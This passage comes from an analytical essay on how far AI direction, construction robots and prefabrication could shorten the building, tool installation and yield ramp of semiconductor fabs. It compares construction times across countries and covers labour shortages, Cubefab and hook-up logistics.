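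The figures from VerWey are more consistent. They cover about 635 new fabs over three decades and run from the start of construction to the start of production, so permit delays before construction can't explain the differences. On average, fabs took 736 days in the Americas, 620 in South Korea and 584 in Japan, which is about 21 percent less time than in the Americas.

The gap widened over time. In the 2010s the United States averaged 918 days per fab and Taiwan 642, or 30 percent fewer. American builders had averaged 665 days in the 1990s, which shows that the country can build faster, although fabs were simpler then. Size doesn't explain the gap. China averaged 655 days for the 32 fabs it built with a capacity of at least 100,000 wafers a month, and no new American fab was that large.

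These averages mix different kinds of chips and owners, and the American figure for the 2010s comes from only 22 plants. They also leave out expansions of existing fabs, which TSMC and Samsung often build. Foreign companies such as Samsung and TSMC own most of the advanced fabs in China, so the speed there can't come only from Chinese management. Local builders, suppliers and officials probably contribute to it.

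Experience is one likely reason. Taiwan built 27 new fabs in the 2010s, only a few more than the United States, but the island is small enough that a crew can finish one plant and start another nearby. An American crew may have to move across the country or take a job on a data centre. Experienced crews also know things that aren't in the drawings, as Blaschitz said of Taiwan. An AI system would have to learn these things by recording crews at work or asking them, and then explain them to people who had never built a fab.

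Nearby suppliers save time when something goes wrong. If a valve is missing, a foundry with a supplier in the same city may be able to get one that afternoon, while a site in Arizona or Texas may have to wait for a shipment. AI can't shorten the distance, but it could reduce delays by predicting shortages and keeping more spare parts on site.

Builders can also save time by adding shifts. Going from 50 hours a week to two ten-hour shifts every day would nearly triple a site's working hours, to 140 a week, and could shorten any task that doesn't depend on a delivery or a fixed wait. The site would also need nearly three times as many crews. AI could plan the handover between shifts, but the extra shifts would make a labour shortage worse.

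### Dates of current American projects

The largest American projects are taking longer than VerWey's averages. TSMC began building in Arizona in 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *US chip fabs face massive 157,000 worker shortfall*. Its first fab there has been in volume production since late 2024, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. Micron started its fab in Boise, Idaho, in 2022 and expects to produce wafers by 2027. Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, is due to begin risk production, an early run before full volume, in 2026. Intel was planning its Ohio plant by 2022 but now expects production to start in 2030 or 2031, Tom's Hardware reports.

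Some of this time was due to TSMC's lack of urgency rather than to limits on how fast it could build. In January 2026, TSMC moved volume production at its second Arizona fab from 2028 to the second half of 2027. Wei said that American customers had asked for chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). Since TSMC could bring the date forward by several months when customers asked, it had not been building as fast as it could, and better scheduling would not have helped much until it wanted to go faster.

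TSMC finished that building in 2025, but it still held no production tools in mid-2026. Before the tools arrive, a chipmaker has to install equipment such as ventilation and show that the temperature, pressure and humidity are stable, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US*. AI could help overlap some of this work with construction. TSMC is already trying to speed up in other ways, and wants to cut construction time to two years, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nd Arizona Fab Reportedly to Install 3nm Gear in 3Q26* (2025).

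### Could AI direction raise output tenfold?

A much larger estimate comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI-directed human labour could raise total physical output about tenfold before robots replace the workers. In the forum version, they write that this could happen "within a few years". They call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

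They reach the figure by multiplying three gains. Studies of mostly manual jobs suggest that the very best workers produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average, so they assume that AI instructions could roughly double each worker's output. The best-run firms are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm, so they assume that better management could triple output. Finally, AI would take over office work, and the people who lost those jobs could double the number of manual workers. Multiplying 2 by 3 by 2 gives 12, which they round to 10. They also allow that AI might direct people better than any human manager does.

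This estimate covers output across the economy, so it doesn't mean builders could finish a fab in a tenth of the time. A country could raise output tenfold by building ten fabs at once, each as slowly as before. Davidson and Hadshar estimate building time separately, at one to two years for a typical new factory, or less than a year when "people are really trying". They expect much faster construction to be very expensive.

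Differences in construction times between countries offer some evidence that better management could save a lot of time. If American builders matched Taiwan's speed, they could cut construction time by between a fifth and a half, using existing methods. McKinsey's 90 improvements suggest that even an expensive project with professional planners could be finished somewhat sooner. The AI systems in the published tests were also much weaker than today's, so their results don't set a limit on what AI can do.

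But a threefold gain from management looks high for fabs. Blaschitz estimates that fabs cost only twice as much to build in the United States as in Taiwan, and Exyte puts the difference between the West and Asia at 50 percent or more. Some of that difference comes from wages, materials and regulation, so crews' hourly output probably differs by less. Davidson and Hadshar's figure also compares average firms with exceptional ones, and the companies that build leading-edge fabs are already specialists that may have less to gain.

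Doubling each worker's output is also uncertain. Advice through a headset could help a pipefitter avoid mistakes and find the right part, but it would not give a beginner an expert's manual skill or help a worker waiting for a chiller. Former office workers would add to the labour supply, but they would need training before they could weld gas lines to clean-room standards.

Multiplying the gains assumes that nothing else holds the project back. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) warns against combining improvements this way for chip manufacturing, because speeding up one stage may not affect the machine that limits the whole factory. The critical path limits a building project in the same way. Suppose that half of a 30-month critical path is labour, and that AI direction makes the workers six times as productive, as Davidson and Hadshar's first two gains imply. The 15 months of labour shrink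 to 2.5, but the 15 months of deliveries, tests and fixed waits remain. The project then takes 17.5 months, so it is only 1.7 times as fast.

AI could also shorten those waits by ordering earlier and overlapping more work, so 17.5 months isn't a minimum. It could plausibly cut the time to build a fab by a third to a half in the United States, and by less in Taiwan. The tenfold claim would then depend mainly on building many more fabs at once. Ten large sites would need about 100,000 workers a day at today's staffing, and still about 50,000 if AI doubled each worker's output.

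## Construction trades and construction machines

Even a perfectly planned fab needs people or machines to dig the foundations, pour the concrete and weld the pipes. Construction robots already do a few of these jobs, mainly repetitive ones on flat, open floors. Installing pipes and cables is much harder for machines, and builders are especially short of people who can do it.

### How many people a site needs

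The trades arrive roughly in the order the building goes up. Equipment operators clear and level the ground. Carpenters build moulds for the concrete, ironworkers place steel bars inside them and later put up the frame, and masons finish the floors. Sheet-metal workers hang the air ducts, electricians run the cables, and pipefitters and welders install the lines for gas, chemicals and water.

Estimates of the total construction workforce differ by a factor of five. Yue's figure of 10,000 workers a day is the highest. Micron expects its New York project to peak at about 4,200 workers a day for about six months, according to the trade publisher ConstructConnect. McKinsey's *New tactics for new talent* estimates about 100 workers for every $1 billion of fab construction, or 2,000 for a $20 billion plant.

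Over the two to three years that McKinsey allows for construction, Exyte's 30 to 40 million hours of labour would require 5,000 to 10,000 people on average, and more at the peak. McKinsey's 2,000 workers would supply only 12 million hours in three years. McKinsey may be counting a narrower group, since it describes around 60 percent of these workers as construction engineering specialists. Micron's lower figure is easier to explain, because the company plans to build its campus in stages through 2041 and doesn't need all its crews at once. A large fab built quickly probably needs well over 5,000 people at its peak, and perhaps more than 10,000.

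The effect of automation depends heavily on how these people divide among the trades. Yue, writing for SEMI, says that mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems can make up roughly 25 percent of a fab's construction cost, far below the two-thirds of building cost given earlier for a fab's services. The lower figure may cover only the systems that an ordinary building also has, and leave out process gases, chemicals and ultrapure water. If two-thirds is closer, and labour is divided in proportion to cost, robots that did all the digging, concrete and steelwork would replace only about a third of the workers.

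### Groundwork, concrete and steel

One person operating an excavator already moves more earth than dozens of people with shovels. An excavator that drives itself would save that one operator but dig no faster, so its main advantage would be longer hours. Bulk digging suits a computer because the ground can be a few centimetres too high or too low until the final levelling, and the machine can compare its bucket's position with a digital model of the site. Digging a trench beside live cables or another crew suits a computer less well, because a mistake there can kill someone.

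Some of the newer technology on construction sites helps machine operators rather than replacing them. By March 2026, Samsung C&T, the Samsung group's construction and trading company, was using a system that monitors excavators as they lift loads, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Robots Tighten Bolts and Deliver Food*. Such a system may prevent accidents.

Some concrete work is easy for a machine and some is hard. Before a pour, ironworkers lay a grid of steel bars and tie them together with wire where they cross. On a wide, flat slab, a robot can travel above the grid and tie thousands of crossings with the same motion. People usually still have to place the bars, though, and columns and walls leave a machine less room to work. Carpenters also have to build moulds in many shapes, including ones that form openings for the air and pipes that pass between a fab's levels. Because the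 floor must meet a strict vibration limit, a robot can't make up for poor accuracy by working faster.

Steel framing involves a similar mix of work. Cranes lift the beams, and ironworkers guide them into position and bolt them together. Tightening the bolts is the easiest part to automate, because the bolts are alike and the tool can record how tight each one is. Samsung C&T's bolt-tightening robot was also in use on building sites by March 2026. The robot and the excavator monitor both won top honours from South Korea's transport ministry, but an award is weak evidence of how many ironworkers the robot replaced. Someone still has to catch each beam, which may be swinging in the wind, and line up the holes before a robot can tighten the bolts.

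### Clean-room floors and ceilings

Construction robots have some of their best working conditions inside the finished shell, where the floor is level and the weather no longer matters. Clean rooms and data centres often have an access floor, a second floor raised on supports above the concrete to leave space for air, pipes and cables. Samsung C&T began using a robot commercially to install these floors in 2021, according to The Asia Business Daily's *High-Risk Tasks Replaced by 'Robots'... Samsung C&T Leads Smart Construction*.

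The robot moves by itself and lays panels that weigh 10 kilograms each. The Asia Business Daily's *Robots Handle Dangerous Tasks and AI Analyzes Safety Data* explains that at some sites the panels go six metres or more above the floor below, so a worker who slips could easily die. The task also suits a machine because the panels are nearly identical and fit a regular grid, and a misplaced one is easy to detect. Crews presumably still deliver the panels, adjust the supports and cut pieces to fit around columns and walls.

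Drilling into ceilings is another good candidate. In a large building, pipes, ducts and cable trays hang from thousands of metal anchors. A worker normally stands on a platform and holds a heavy hammer drill overhead, risking a fall or a shoulder injury. Samsung C&T (2021) says the vibration was so strong that a person had to rest after drilling two or three holes, while a robot could continue for as long as it had power.

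The company introduced its first robot for installing anchors in 2019 and its third version in 2021. Samsung C&T (2022) says it developed the robot for the ceilings of underground car parks, where the anchors hold sprinkler pipes and lights, and was using it in the field. Car parks are an easy place to start because they have low ceilings, flat floors and few obstacles. A fab's ceilings are often much higher, and other crews may be working underneath. The robot would be most useful if it drilled before the pipes and ducts went up, but engineers would then have to finalise the position of every anchor earlier than they do now.

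All these accounts rely on the company that built the robots, and they focus more on safety than on labour saved. To judge the saving, a site owner would have to count everyone who sets up, moves and watches the machine. Suppose a worker averages 20 holes an hour over a whole shift, including rests. A robot drills 60 an hour while running, but it spends half the shift moving, charging or waiting for people to clear the area, so it averages 30. With one full-time attendant, the labour per hole falls by a third. With two, the robot still averages 30 holes an hour, while the two attendants could have drilled 40 by hand.

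### Pipes, ducts and cables

Machines can already weld pipes well. In orbital welding, the pipe stays still while a welding head travels around it at a controlled speed, so that each weld closely matches the last. This consistency matters in a fab's gas lines, where a rough seam can trap moisture or release particles that ruin wafers. Samsung C&T uses a version that circles the pipe on a guide ring. The company says it improves speed and quality, and can weld pipes in tight corners or high above the floor, where the work is awkward or dangerous for a person.

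Welding is only part of joining two pipes. A pipefitter also measures the gap, cuts the pipe, squares and cleans the ends, lines them up and clamps them. For high-purity lines, the crew fills the pipe with a clean, unreactive gas to stop the hot metal from oxidising. After the weld, someone inspects it and tests the line for leaks. If all this other work takes 30 minutes and welding by hand takes 10, a machine that welds in 5 minutes cuts the total by an eighth, from 40 minutes to 35. The saving grows if one person can run several welding heads at once, but other people still have to prepare the joints.

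Ducts are large and fairly light, so lifting one is easier than getting it past everything else hanging from the ceiling. Lines for chemicals and pure water are often plastic, and installers join many of them by melting the ends together. A machine can control the temperature and pressure of that joint, but someone still has to bring the pipe to the right place.

Cables are probably the hardest thing for robots to install. They bend unpredictably, and electricians have to pull them through long trays and around corners. At each end, electricians strip the insulation and fasten the wires to one of many kinds of terminal. A robot would need both dexterous hands and accurate drawings to do this work. A wrong connection can look correct until someone turns on the power, and it could then damage equipment far away.

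Many machines have trouble getting to the work. In 2021 Samsung C&T said that robot arms were already common and that builders now needed a mobile base to carry them. A wheeled base works well on an access floor or in an empty car park. In the sub-fab it would have to pass pumps, cabinets and half-finished pipework, and the clear route might change every day. General-purpose robots may eventually move through such spaces more easily. For now, the machines suit a few tasks in which they can stay on one kind of surface and repeat one motion, and people do the work before and after.

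### Moving the work into a factory

Builders can avoid many of these problems with off-site manufacturing, also called prefabrication, in which workers assemble parts of the building in a factory and send them to the site by truck. For example, they might build a steel frame the size of a shipping container, fill it with pipes, ducts and cable trays, and test the pipes for leaks before the frame leaves the factory. At the site, a crane lifts the frame into place and a crew connects it to the next one.

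Suppose each frame holds 20 pipes, and each pipe has five joints inside the frame and one where it meets the next frame. A crew installing the pipes piece by piece would make 120 joints on site, while a crew installing the prefabricated frame would make 20. The other 100 joints still need welding, but in the factory workers can bring the pipe to the welding machine, at waist height and under good light. The factory can also start while site crews are still pouring foundations, which shortens the critical path even if prefabrication saves no labour.

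How many site workers a builder saves by moving work to a factory depends on how much of the job consists of pipes, ducts and cables. If they account for two-thirds of the work and the builder moves half of that to a factory, a site that would have needed 10,000 workers would need about 6,700. If they account for only a quarter, it would need 8,750. Some of the workers no longer needed on site would be needed in the factory, but they could live in another state, and a factory with steady orders can train them once and keep them for years.

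Trucks, bridges and cranes limit how large a frame can be. Smaller frames are easier to move, but they need more connections between them, and these are the most difficult connections to make because both ends are already fixed. If a frame with 20 pipes stands a centimetre too far to the left, all 20 will miss the pipes they should meet, and a pipefitter has to close the gaps. A robot would need to measure each gap and shape a new piece to fit, which is harder than repeating a weld.

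Prefabrication also requires designers to make decisions earlier. SEMI notes that it needs close coordination among suppliers, and early agreement between the designers, the builders and the teams that install the equipment. This can be difficult in a fab, because the chipmaker may change its choice of process tools during construction. Pipefitters on an ordinary site can reroute the pipes after such a change, but with prefabrication the factory may already have built a frame that no longer fits.

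Builders have also tried setting up a factory on the construction site. One high-rise method put a covered workspace with cranes and robots on top of the tower. The workspace and its machines weighed about 2,000 tons, more than all the steel in the building below, and the builders couldn't reuse the expensive structure. A fab is wide and low, so a travelling roof might suit it better, but the contractor would have to spread the cost over several similar projects.

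### What became of Cubefab

The most ambitious form of prefabrication is a chip plant delivered as a kit. In 2023 Nanotronics, a New York company that made inspection systems for factories, announced a plan for one, called Cubefab. It said that builders could put up each fab in less than a year and that each automated fab would need only about 30 people to run it. It hoped to begin a prototype in New York or Kuwait by the end of that year, according to Slashdot's *Startup Aims to Build Hundreds of Chip Factories*, which relays a report by Fast Company.

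Architizer's *Nanotronics Cubefabs* describes a central building, the Cube, with one to four fabs attached. A customer could start with one fab and add more later. The pieces would fit in a 40-foot shipping container or on a flatbed truck, according to Harper's *Nanotronics promises modular, shippable chip fab facilities*.

In April 2024, *A Chip Fab Business Grows in Brooklyn* (Lin, 2024) described Nanotronics as still developing plans, while the company continued to say that a Cubefab could be running within a year. In June 2025, *The CEO building the 'Ikea of factories' wants to democratize semiconductor production* (Varanasi, 2025) said that Nanotronics "builds" these plants, but the chief executive, Matthew Putman, was still talking about a "vision" of regions making their own chips.

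By early 2026 the company had renamed itself CubeFabs and was handing its main inspection product to a separate firm. It now wants to make devices from gallium oxide, a material for power electronics. CubeFabs' *The Factories of the Future are Here* calls the plants "operational technology" and claims the company has proved that they can produce this material profitably. The article names no plant or customer, gives no production figures, and cites only slides from the company's own presentation. The CubeFabs product page doesn't identify a working plant either.

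Probably nobody has finished a complete Cubefab. A small plant could be running privately for a customer who wants no publicity, but a company that sells factories has good reason to show off its first one. The plan therefore provides no evidence yet that prefabrication can cut construction to less than a year.

Even a successful Cubefab would have little bearing on leading-edge chipmaking. Each of its fabs has two clean rooms of 172 square metres, and Harper says they would make power switches, not processors. A full plant with four fabs covers about 84,500 square feet by Architizer's measurements, while Micron's New York buildings would cover 4.8 million, about 57 times as much. Nanotronics priced the four-fab plant at under $100 million, roughly a quarter of the price of one of ASML's newest EUV machines.

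The staff of 30 operators is also less impressive than it sounds, because it mainly reflects the Cubefab's small size. An advanced logic fab with 3,000 workers and a cost of $20 billion employs 0.15 people for every $1 million of investment. A Cubefab employs 1.2 if the 30 operators run a single fab that costs a quarter of the $100 million, or 0.3 if they run all four, though cost is a crude measure of a plant's size.

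InchFab, an American start-up, builds chipmaking systems about the size of a shipping container for $5 million to $15 million each, according to TechRadar's *'Just imagine what could get done'* (2026). They use wafers about 100 millimetres across, with one-ninth the area of a 300-millimetre wafer. Mitchell Hsing, a co-founder, says the company can often match the prices of an older type of foundry on specialised industrial and aerospace work, but that lithography remains its main limitation. A company can therefore ship a small, simple fab in boxes, but this doesn't solve the problem of joining thousands of boxes into a large fab.

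### The labour shortage and the next bust

The shortage of skilled people may already be delaying American fabs. Karsten and Koslosky (2026) write in *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* that major projects in Arizona and Ohio have reportedly run late and over budget because builders could not find enough tradespeople, especially electricians and pipefitters with clean-room experience. Their report, for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, is about the people who run fabs and mentions construction only briefly, so it is little help in estimating how many months of delay the shortage caused. The shortage can't explain the whole delay in Arizona, since TSMC was able to bring its second fab forward when customers asked.

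Demand for these workers is very high. By January 2026, companies had announced more than 140 semiconductor projects in 30 American states, with over $640 billion of planned private investment, according to Karsten and Koslosky. McKinsey says public infrastructure spending has drawn on the same carpenters and pipefitters, often for jobs that don't require the extra skills needed in a fab, so an electrician who could work in a clean room may find an easier job elsewhere.

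Yue says there are also too few workers with ten or twenty years of practice, because experienced workers are retiring while the next generation is only beginning. Yue proposes splitting a large contract, such as the electrical work, into smaller packages and pairing experienced firms with new ones. The new firms learn the work, but they need close supervision, and the best supervisors are often the experienced people who are already scarce.

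The robots in use today would help these trades only indirectly. A robot that ties bars or tightens bolts frees ironworkers, who can't take over an electrician's job without years of training. The anchor robot is more useful because the anchors hold up pipes and lights, so each hour it saves may free an hour of a pipefitter's or electrician's time. Prefabrication also helps if the factory can recruit people who would never have moved to the site.

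Karsten and Koslosky also warn that the current building boom is temporary and that, unless other projects follow, the specialised workers will scatter when it ends. The next company that wants to expand or modernise a fab will then face the same shortage and have to pay for the same training again. Suppose a region has 10,000 fab builders in 2027 and no fab to build in 2029. Most will have moved or changed jobs by 2031, and those who return will have missed several years of changes in the work.

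Robots suit a boom-and-bust industry better than people do in some ways, because they keep their capabilities when a project ends and a contractor can store them or send them to another state. But a contractor who expects a bust will hesitate to buy an expensive machine, and the robot's maker may go out of business before the next boom. Robots that also work on other buildings carry less of this risk. Samsung C&T can use its anchor robot in car parks and its floor robot in data centres, while a machine that only installs a fab's gas lines would stand idle when nobody was building fabs.

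Chip companies could soften the boom and bust in construction work by building their fabs one after another. Micron's plan to build in stages until 2041 should give crews in New York steadier work than building four fabs at once would, but the later fabs would open years after they could have. A company in a hurry to expand would build its fabs at the same time, which would make the boom and bust worse.

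### Concrete, weather and bats

Some delays would remain even if a site needed no human labour. Concrete hardens through a chemical reaction between cement and water, which takes the same time whether a person or a robot poured the concrete. Builders wait until it is strong enough before they remove the supports or put heavy loads on it. If a fab has four concrete levels and each must harden for ten days before anything is built on it, the waits add up to 40 days.

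Much of this depends on the choice of material and method. A mix that hardens in five days would cut the total to 20 days, though it may cost more, and thick concrete that heats up too quickly can crack. Crews can also divide a floor into sections and work on one while another hardens. Precast concrete would save the most time, because it hardens in a factory while other crews are still digging. But a precast floor has joints between its pieces, so the engineers would have to show that the finished floor is stiff enough to meet the fab's vibration limit.

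Builders have fewer ways to avoid weather delays. A crane has to stop in high wind whether a person or an AI system is operating it, and heavy rain can flood an excavation. Machines could keep working on hot afternoons, when people would need to rest, and at night, when a crew would be tired. Builders can also heat fresh concrete in winter or put a temporary roof over part of the site. Once the permanent roof and walls are up, most of the remaining work does not depend on the weather, so finishing them sooner reduces these delays.

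Companies already allow for such problems in the construction dates they announce, but they rarely separate the causes. In November 2025 Micron moved the opening of its first New York fab from 2028 to 2030. Micron said it based the change on how long other companies had taken to build on new American sites, according to the trade publication Construction Dive. Those building times would reflect labour shortages and late deliveries as well as weather and the time concrete takes to harden, so we can't tell from Micron's two-year delay how long construction would take without human workers.

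Micron also had to clear its trees by March 31, before the nesting season of the Indiana bat. ConstructConnect reported that the clearing would take two months, so the work had to begin soon after the final approvals. If more machines had cleared the site in two weeks, approval could have come as late as mid-March, but April would still have been too late.

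## Installing the production tools and reaching good yield

When the clean room is ready, trucks deliver the process tools, as many as 2,000 for a large fab. Installers unpack, place, connect and test each one. Process engineers then get the tools working together well enough to make good chips. Software already does some of the tuning, but people still make nearly all the connections. Reaching a good yield is also slow because a full test of the process takes months, which has little to do with labour.

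### From the loading dock to the clean-room floor

Movers unpack a tool in stages so that dirt from the journey stays outside. MIT.nano's *Equipment Move In and Wipe Down Proceedure* (2022), written for a university clean room, bans cardboard, paper and wood from the room where staff clean incoming equipment. Staff must put on gloves, a frock, and shoe, hair and face covers before opening the inner door. The movers then take the tool to its marked position, and installers adjust its feet until it is level.

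EUV machines are the hardest tools to move into a fab. Intel's Fab 34 in Ireland received its first one in March 2022, from an Intel development fab in Oregon. According to Engineers Ireland's *Fab news*, the machine has 100,000 parts, 3,000 cables and 40,000 bolts, and travelled on four Boeing 747 cargo planes and more than 35 trucks. It extends through four levels of the plant. Intel raised the ceiling by ten feet to fit the cranes used to assemble it, and spent 18 months preparing the building. More than 100 ASML employees helped assemble it and set it up, alongside Intel staff and outside contractors.

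ASML's newest lithography machine, called High-NA, has optics that collect more light and can print finer features than earlier models. Intel says its first one came to Oregon in more than 250 crates and weighed over 150 metric tons. An ASML spokesperson said installing it took 250 engineers and six months, according to Data Center Knowledge's *ASML Shows Off $380M, 165-Ton Machine Behind AI Shift*. If all 250 worked full time, that is 125 person-years, though teams probably came and went as the work changed.

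It isn't clear whether the six months included calibration. Tom's Hardware's *Intel completes assembly of first commercial High-NA EUV chipmaking tool* includes it in the six months, but Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever* says calibration would come afterwards. This was the first commercial machine of its kind, so later ones should take less time.

ASML has already found one way to save time without robots. The older method was to assemble a whole machine at ASML, test it, take it apart and rebuild it at the customer's fab. For Intel, ASML tested the modules separately and sent them straight to Oregon. *Intel Completes Second ASML High-NA EUV Machine Installation* reports that this avoids having to take the machine apart and rebuild it. But a fault between two modules may first appear at the customer's fab, far from the people who built them.

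Cranes lift the heavy modules, but people still have to guide each one into place, bolt it down and plug in the cables. ASML makes only dozens of EUV machines a year, so a robot built just to install them would rarely be used. A general-purpose robot could be a better investment if it could also install the other 2,000 tools.

### How many connections a fab needs

Exyte's figures for a large fab imply 100,000 connections, but Semiconductor Digest reported "over 50,000". The lower total is probably a mistake, since it would mean an average of only about 25 connections per tool.

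Other counts suggest that the higher figure is closer. *Optimized Installation Flow* (Gabai and Sacks, 2020) describes a typical installation as having 50 to 70 utilities and more than 100 connections, which would mean over 200,000 connections for 2,000 tools. That count may include every joint along a line, while Exyte counts only the places where lines meet the tool. The EUV machine in Ireland has about 700 connection points. A reasonable estimate for a large fab is around 100,000 lines to hook up, with more joints than that.

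At this scale, a robot would have to be extremely reliable. If it made 99.9 percent of 100,000 connections correctly, it would leave 100 bad ones, and a single leaking gas line can shut down a tool or poison someone.

Crews do some of the work before the tool arrives. *Closing the Loop*, by the American construction company JE Dunn, explains that factories often mount the main pipes on racks and that site crews then prepare the connections under the raised floor. Hook-up covers the last stretch between those pipes and the tool. It is hard to do in a factory because both ends are already fixed in place, as with the joints between prefabricated frames.

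### Power, leaks and signatures

Engineers switch a tool on in stages, starting with the least dangerous supplies. NY Creates' *Equipment Commissioning Procedure* (2025) sets out the rules for a group of chip research sites in New York State. Staff first check the wiring for wrong connections, poor grounding and short circuits. The tool can then receive electricity, vacuum, and harmless gases and liquids, so engineers can test its moving parts. It receives toxic and flammable materials only after staff have tested the exhaust ducts, gas detectors and safety switches. Crews must fix every remaining defect before the final approval. JE Dunn describes a similar order for commercial fabs.

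Every line also needs a leak test. In *Appendix 7 Leak Check procedure*, from a pump manual, a technician fills the system with helium and moves a detector probe around all the joints, seals and fittings. Ordinary air contains very little helium, so the detector can pick up a tiny leak. The technician then tightens or replaces the faulty part and tests again. For the purest gases, crews also run clean gas through the line and measure how much moisture, oxygen and dust comes out.

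A robot could carry the helium probe, but it would have to reach joints behind other pipes. Turning on cooling water could be automated without a robot. NY Creates assigns two technicians to this job. One opens a valve slightly and listens or feels for flowing water for two minutes, while the other watches the pressure elsewhere and warns by phone if it drops. A motorised valve connected to a pressure gauge could do the same work, but the fab would have to pay for thousands of these valves and may use some of them only a few times.

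Approvals add waiting time to the physical work. NY Creates lists seven groups that may need to sign, and staff must request a utility at least 48 business hours before they want it turned on. AI could check the test records and request several utilities at once. A person would probably still have to approve the first flow of a toxic gas, for the same reason a person has to certify an air permit.

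### Why people still do the hook-up

Lack of space is one problem for robots. Gabai and Sacks describe four or more trades working in congested areas on three floors, often while the rest of the fab is running. A technician can lie on the floor, reach behind a pump and find a fitting by touch. A robot with a large arm may not fit, and if it knocks a pipe, it could stop production on a neighboring tool.

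The fittings vary widely between tools. One tool may need welded steel gas lines, plastic drains, flexible hoses, thick power cables and data plugs, and the next may have all of them in different places. Any robot that works in the clean room must also shed almost no particles, even from its joints and cables.

Drawings are often wrong, and a robot would depend on them more than a pipefitter does. Ghosh (2015), in *Analyzing the Impact of Building Information Modeling (BIM) on Labor Productivity*, observed crews installing tools at a chip plant and found that unreliable digital models were associated with rework and lost time. Mistakes can also stay hidden for months. ABM, which sells services to fabs, says in *A phase-by-phase guide to semiconductor readiness* that misrouted lines usually turn up during final testing, after the crews have left. Daily photo checks by AI could catch many of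 these mistakes before then.

Some of the knowledge this work requires isn't in any drawing. Before Fab 34 opened, a group of Intel engineers and managers spent years working with EUV in Oregon and then moved to Ireland to teach the local team. Mikko Urho, who runs a robot simulation software company, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Takes Aim At Chip Industry Workforce Training* that retiring welders know a lot about their work that nobody has written down. A company that wants AI to learn from recordings of their work has to start recording before they retire.

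Toolmakers may also restrict who can work on their machines. According to ASML's *Customer support*, the company offers its own install engineers, who follow its standard procedures, to customers who want to move a machine. A supplier that guarantees a tool's performance has good reason to reject a robot it hasn't tested. The contracts are usually private, so it is hard to tell how often a warranty would rule out robots.

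Toolmakers could remove several of these obstacles by changing the tools. *Method for installation of semiconductor fabrication tools*, a patent application, proposes standard modules that crews install before a tool arrives, so that each gas or liquid needs fewer connections. If every tool had the same plugs in the same place, a fairly simple robot could connect them. Standard connections would take years to spread, because hundreds of tool designs would have to change and fabs would still have their old tools.

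Contractors seem to expect more from AI in planning than in manual work. In Exyte's *Tool Install on increasingly complex semiconductor projects*, project manager Mark Mak predicts that AI will plan the order of installation, reschedule late tasks and help connect old tools to new software, but he doesn't mention robots doing the hook-up. He also describes a workshop in Singapore that built more than 1,000 modules for a Malaysian project, so some of the work is already moving to workshops, where machines are easier to use.

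### Faster installation without robots

Better planning has already cut hook-up time substantially. Gabai, who managed construction for Intel in Israel, and Sacks compared 199 tool installations at three fabs in 2018 and 2019. The 91 that managers ran in the usual way took 8 percent less time than the company's standard schedule. For another 75, managers started fewer jobs at once, waited until every part and drawing was ready, kept each crew on one job until it was finished, and prefabricated more of the pipework. These took 48 percent less time than the standard schedule, with no overtime or extra workers.

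The researchers worried that crews had worked faster because managers were paying them special attention, so they used the new method for all of the next 33 installations. These took 42 percent less time than scheduled. This makes the result more convincing, though managers could still have been watching closely, and the company did not randomly assign jobs to methods.

The time saved also depends on which period is measured. In one example, a job that would normally take 37 working days took two and a half on site. But a workshop had already prepared large pipes and cables, and the crew started only when everything was ready, so the time from ordering the tool to using it may have fallen much less.

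Even so, a saving of this size could matter a lot to a new fab. Suppose it has 2,000 tools, each takes 37 working days to install, and crews can work on 200 at once. Installation would take ten rounds, or 370 working days, about a year and a half. A 45 percent cut would reduce this to about 204 working days, or ten months, if the tools arrived on time. AI could help managers plan this way on every site, but people had already done so without it.

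### Calibration and test wafers

Once the tool is running, machines do more of the work. Its robots load the wafers, and its software controls temperature, pressure and gas flow. Engineers decide what to test, investigate strange results and open the tool when something needs adjusting. Machines already do much of the routine calibration under human supervision.

The Maryland NanoCenter, a university laboratory, has a checklist for qualifying tools. Staff count the particles in the tool, calibrate its gas flows and check the chamber for unwanted gases. They then adjust the process and repeat the best version at least 20 times to learn how much the results normally vary. If the maker hasn't said how often the tool needs maintenance, the laboratory processes 1,000 test wafers to find out. A production fab would need stricter tests.

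AI can't remove the need for these repeated runs, because a few successful runs are weak evidence that failures are rare. A tool that fails 14 percent of the time would still pass 20 test runs in a row about once in 20 tries. To show with 95 percent confidence that a tool fails less than once in a thousand runs, engineers would need about 3,000 successes in a row. Measurements such as film thickness make this easier, because they show how close each wafer came to failing. AI could use them to spot a problem much earlier.

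### Why the ramp takes so long

A fab full of working tools can still produce mostly bad chips. Defects ruin a larger share of chips when the chips are larger, and many AI chips are very large. In a simple model with randomly scattered defects, the yield is e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield is about 90 percent for a chip of 1 square centimetre and 45 percent for a chip of 8 square centimetres. Halving the defects raises the larger chip's yield to 67 percent, so the fab gets almost 50 percent more good chips from the same number of wafers.

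Finding the cause of a defect can take a long time, because a mistake early in the process may not show up until hundreds of steps later. Suppose a wafer goes through 1,000 steps in 90 days. A fault at step 50 that appears at step 350 stays hidden for 27 days. If the fab starts 20,000 wafers a month, about 18,000 more wafers will have gone through the faulty step by then.

In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an engineer who builds AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States argues that the ramp to good yield would be slow. The engineer writes that leading-edge fabs have historically needed one to two years of trials to improve their yield, and that a single run can take months. If each run takes three months and depends on the result of the last, only about four fit into a year, or four to eight into one to two years.

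Faster analysis would shorten this schedule only slightly. If engineers take two weeks to study each result and choose the next change, a round takes 104 days. An AI system that did this work in one day would cut the round to 91 days. Eight rounds would then take about two years instead of two years and three months.

### Getting more from each year

Engineers can get some answers without waiting three months for a full run. They make a partial run, often called a short loop, that includes only the steps they want to study. If 100 steps take nine days, they could try up to 40 changes in a year, each based on the last result. A short loop can show whether a trench has the right shape, but it may miss a problem that the trench causes 300 steps later.

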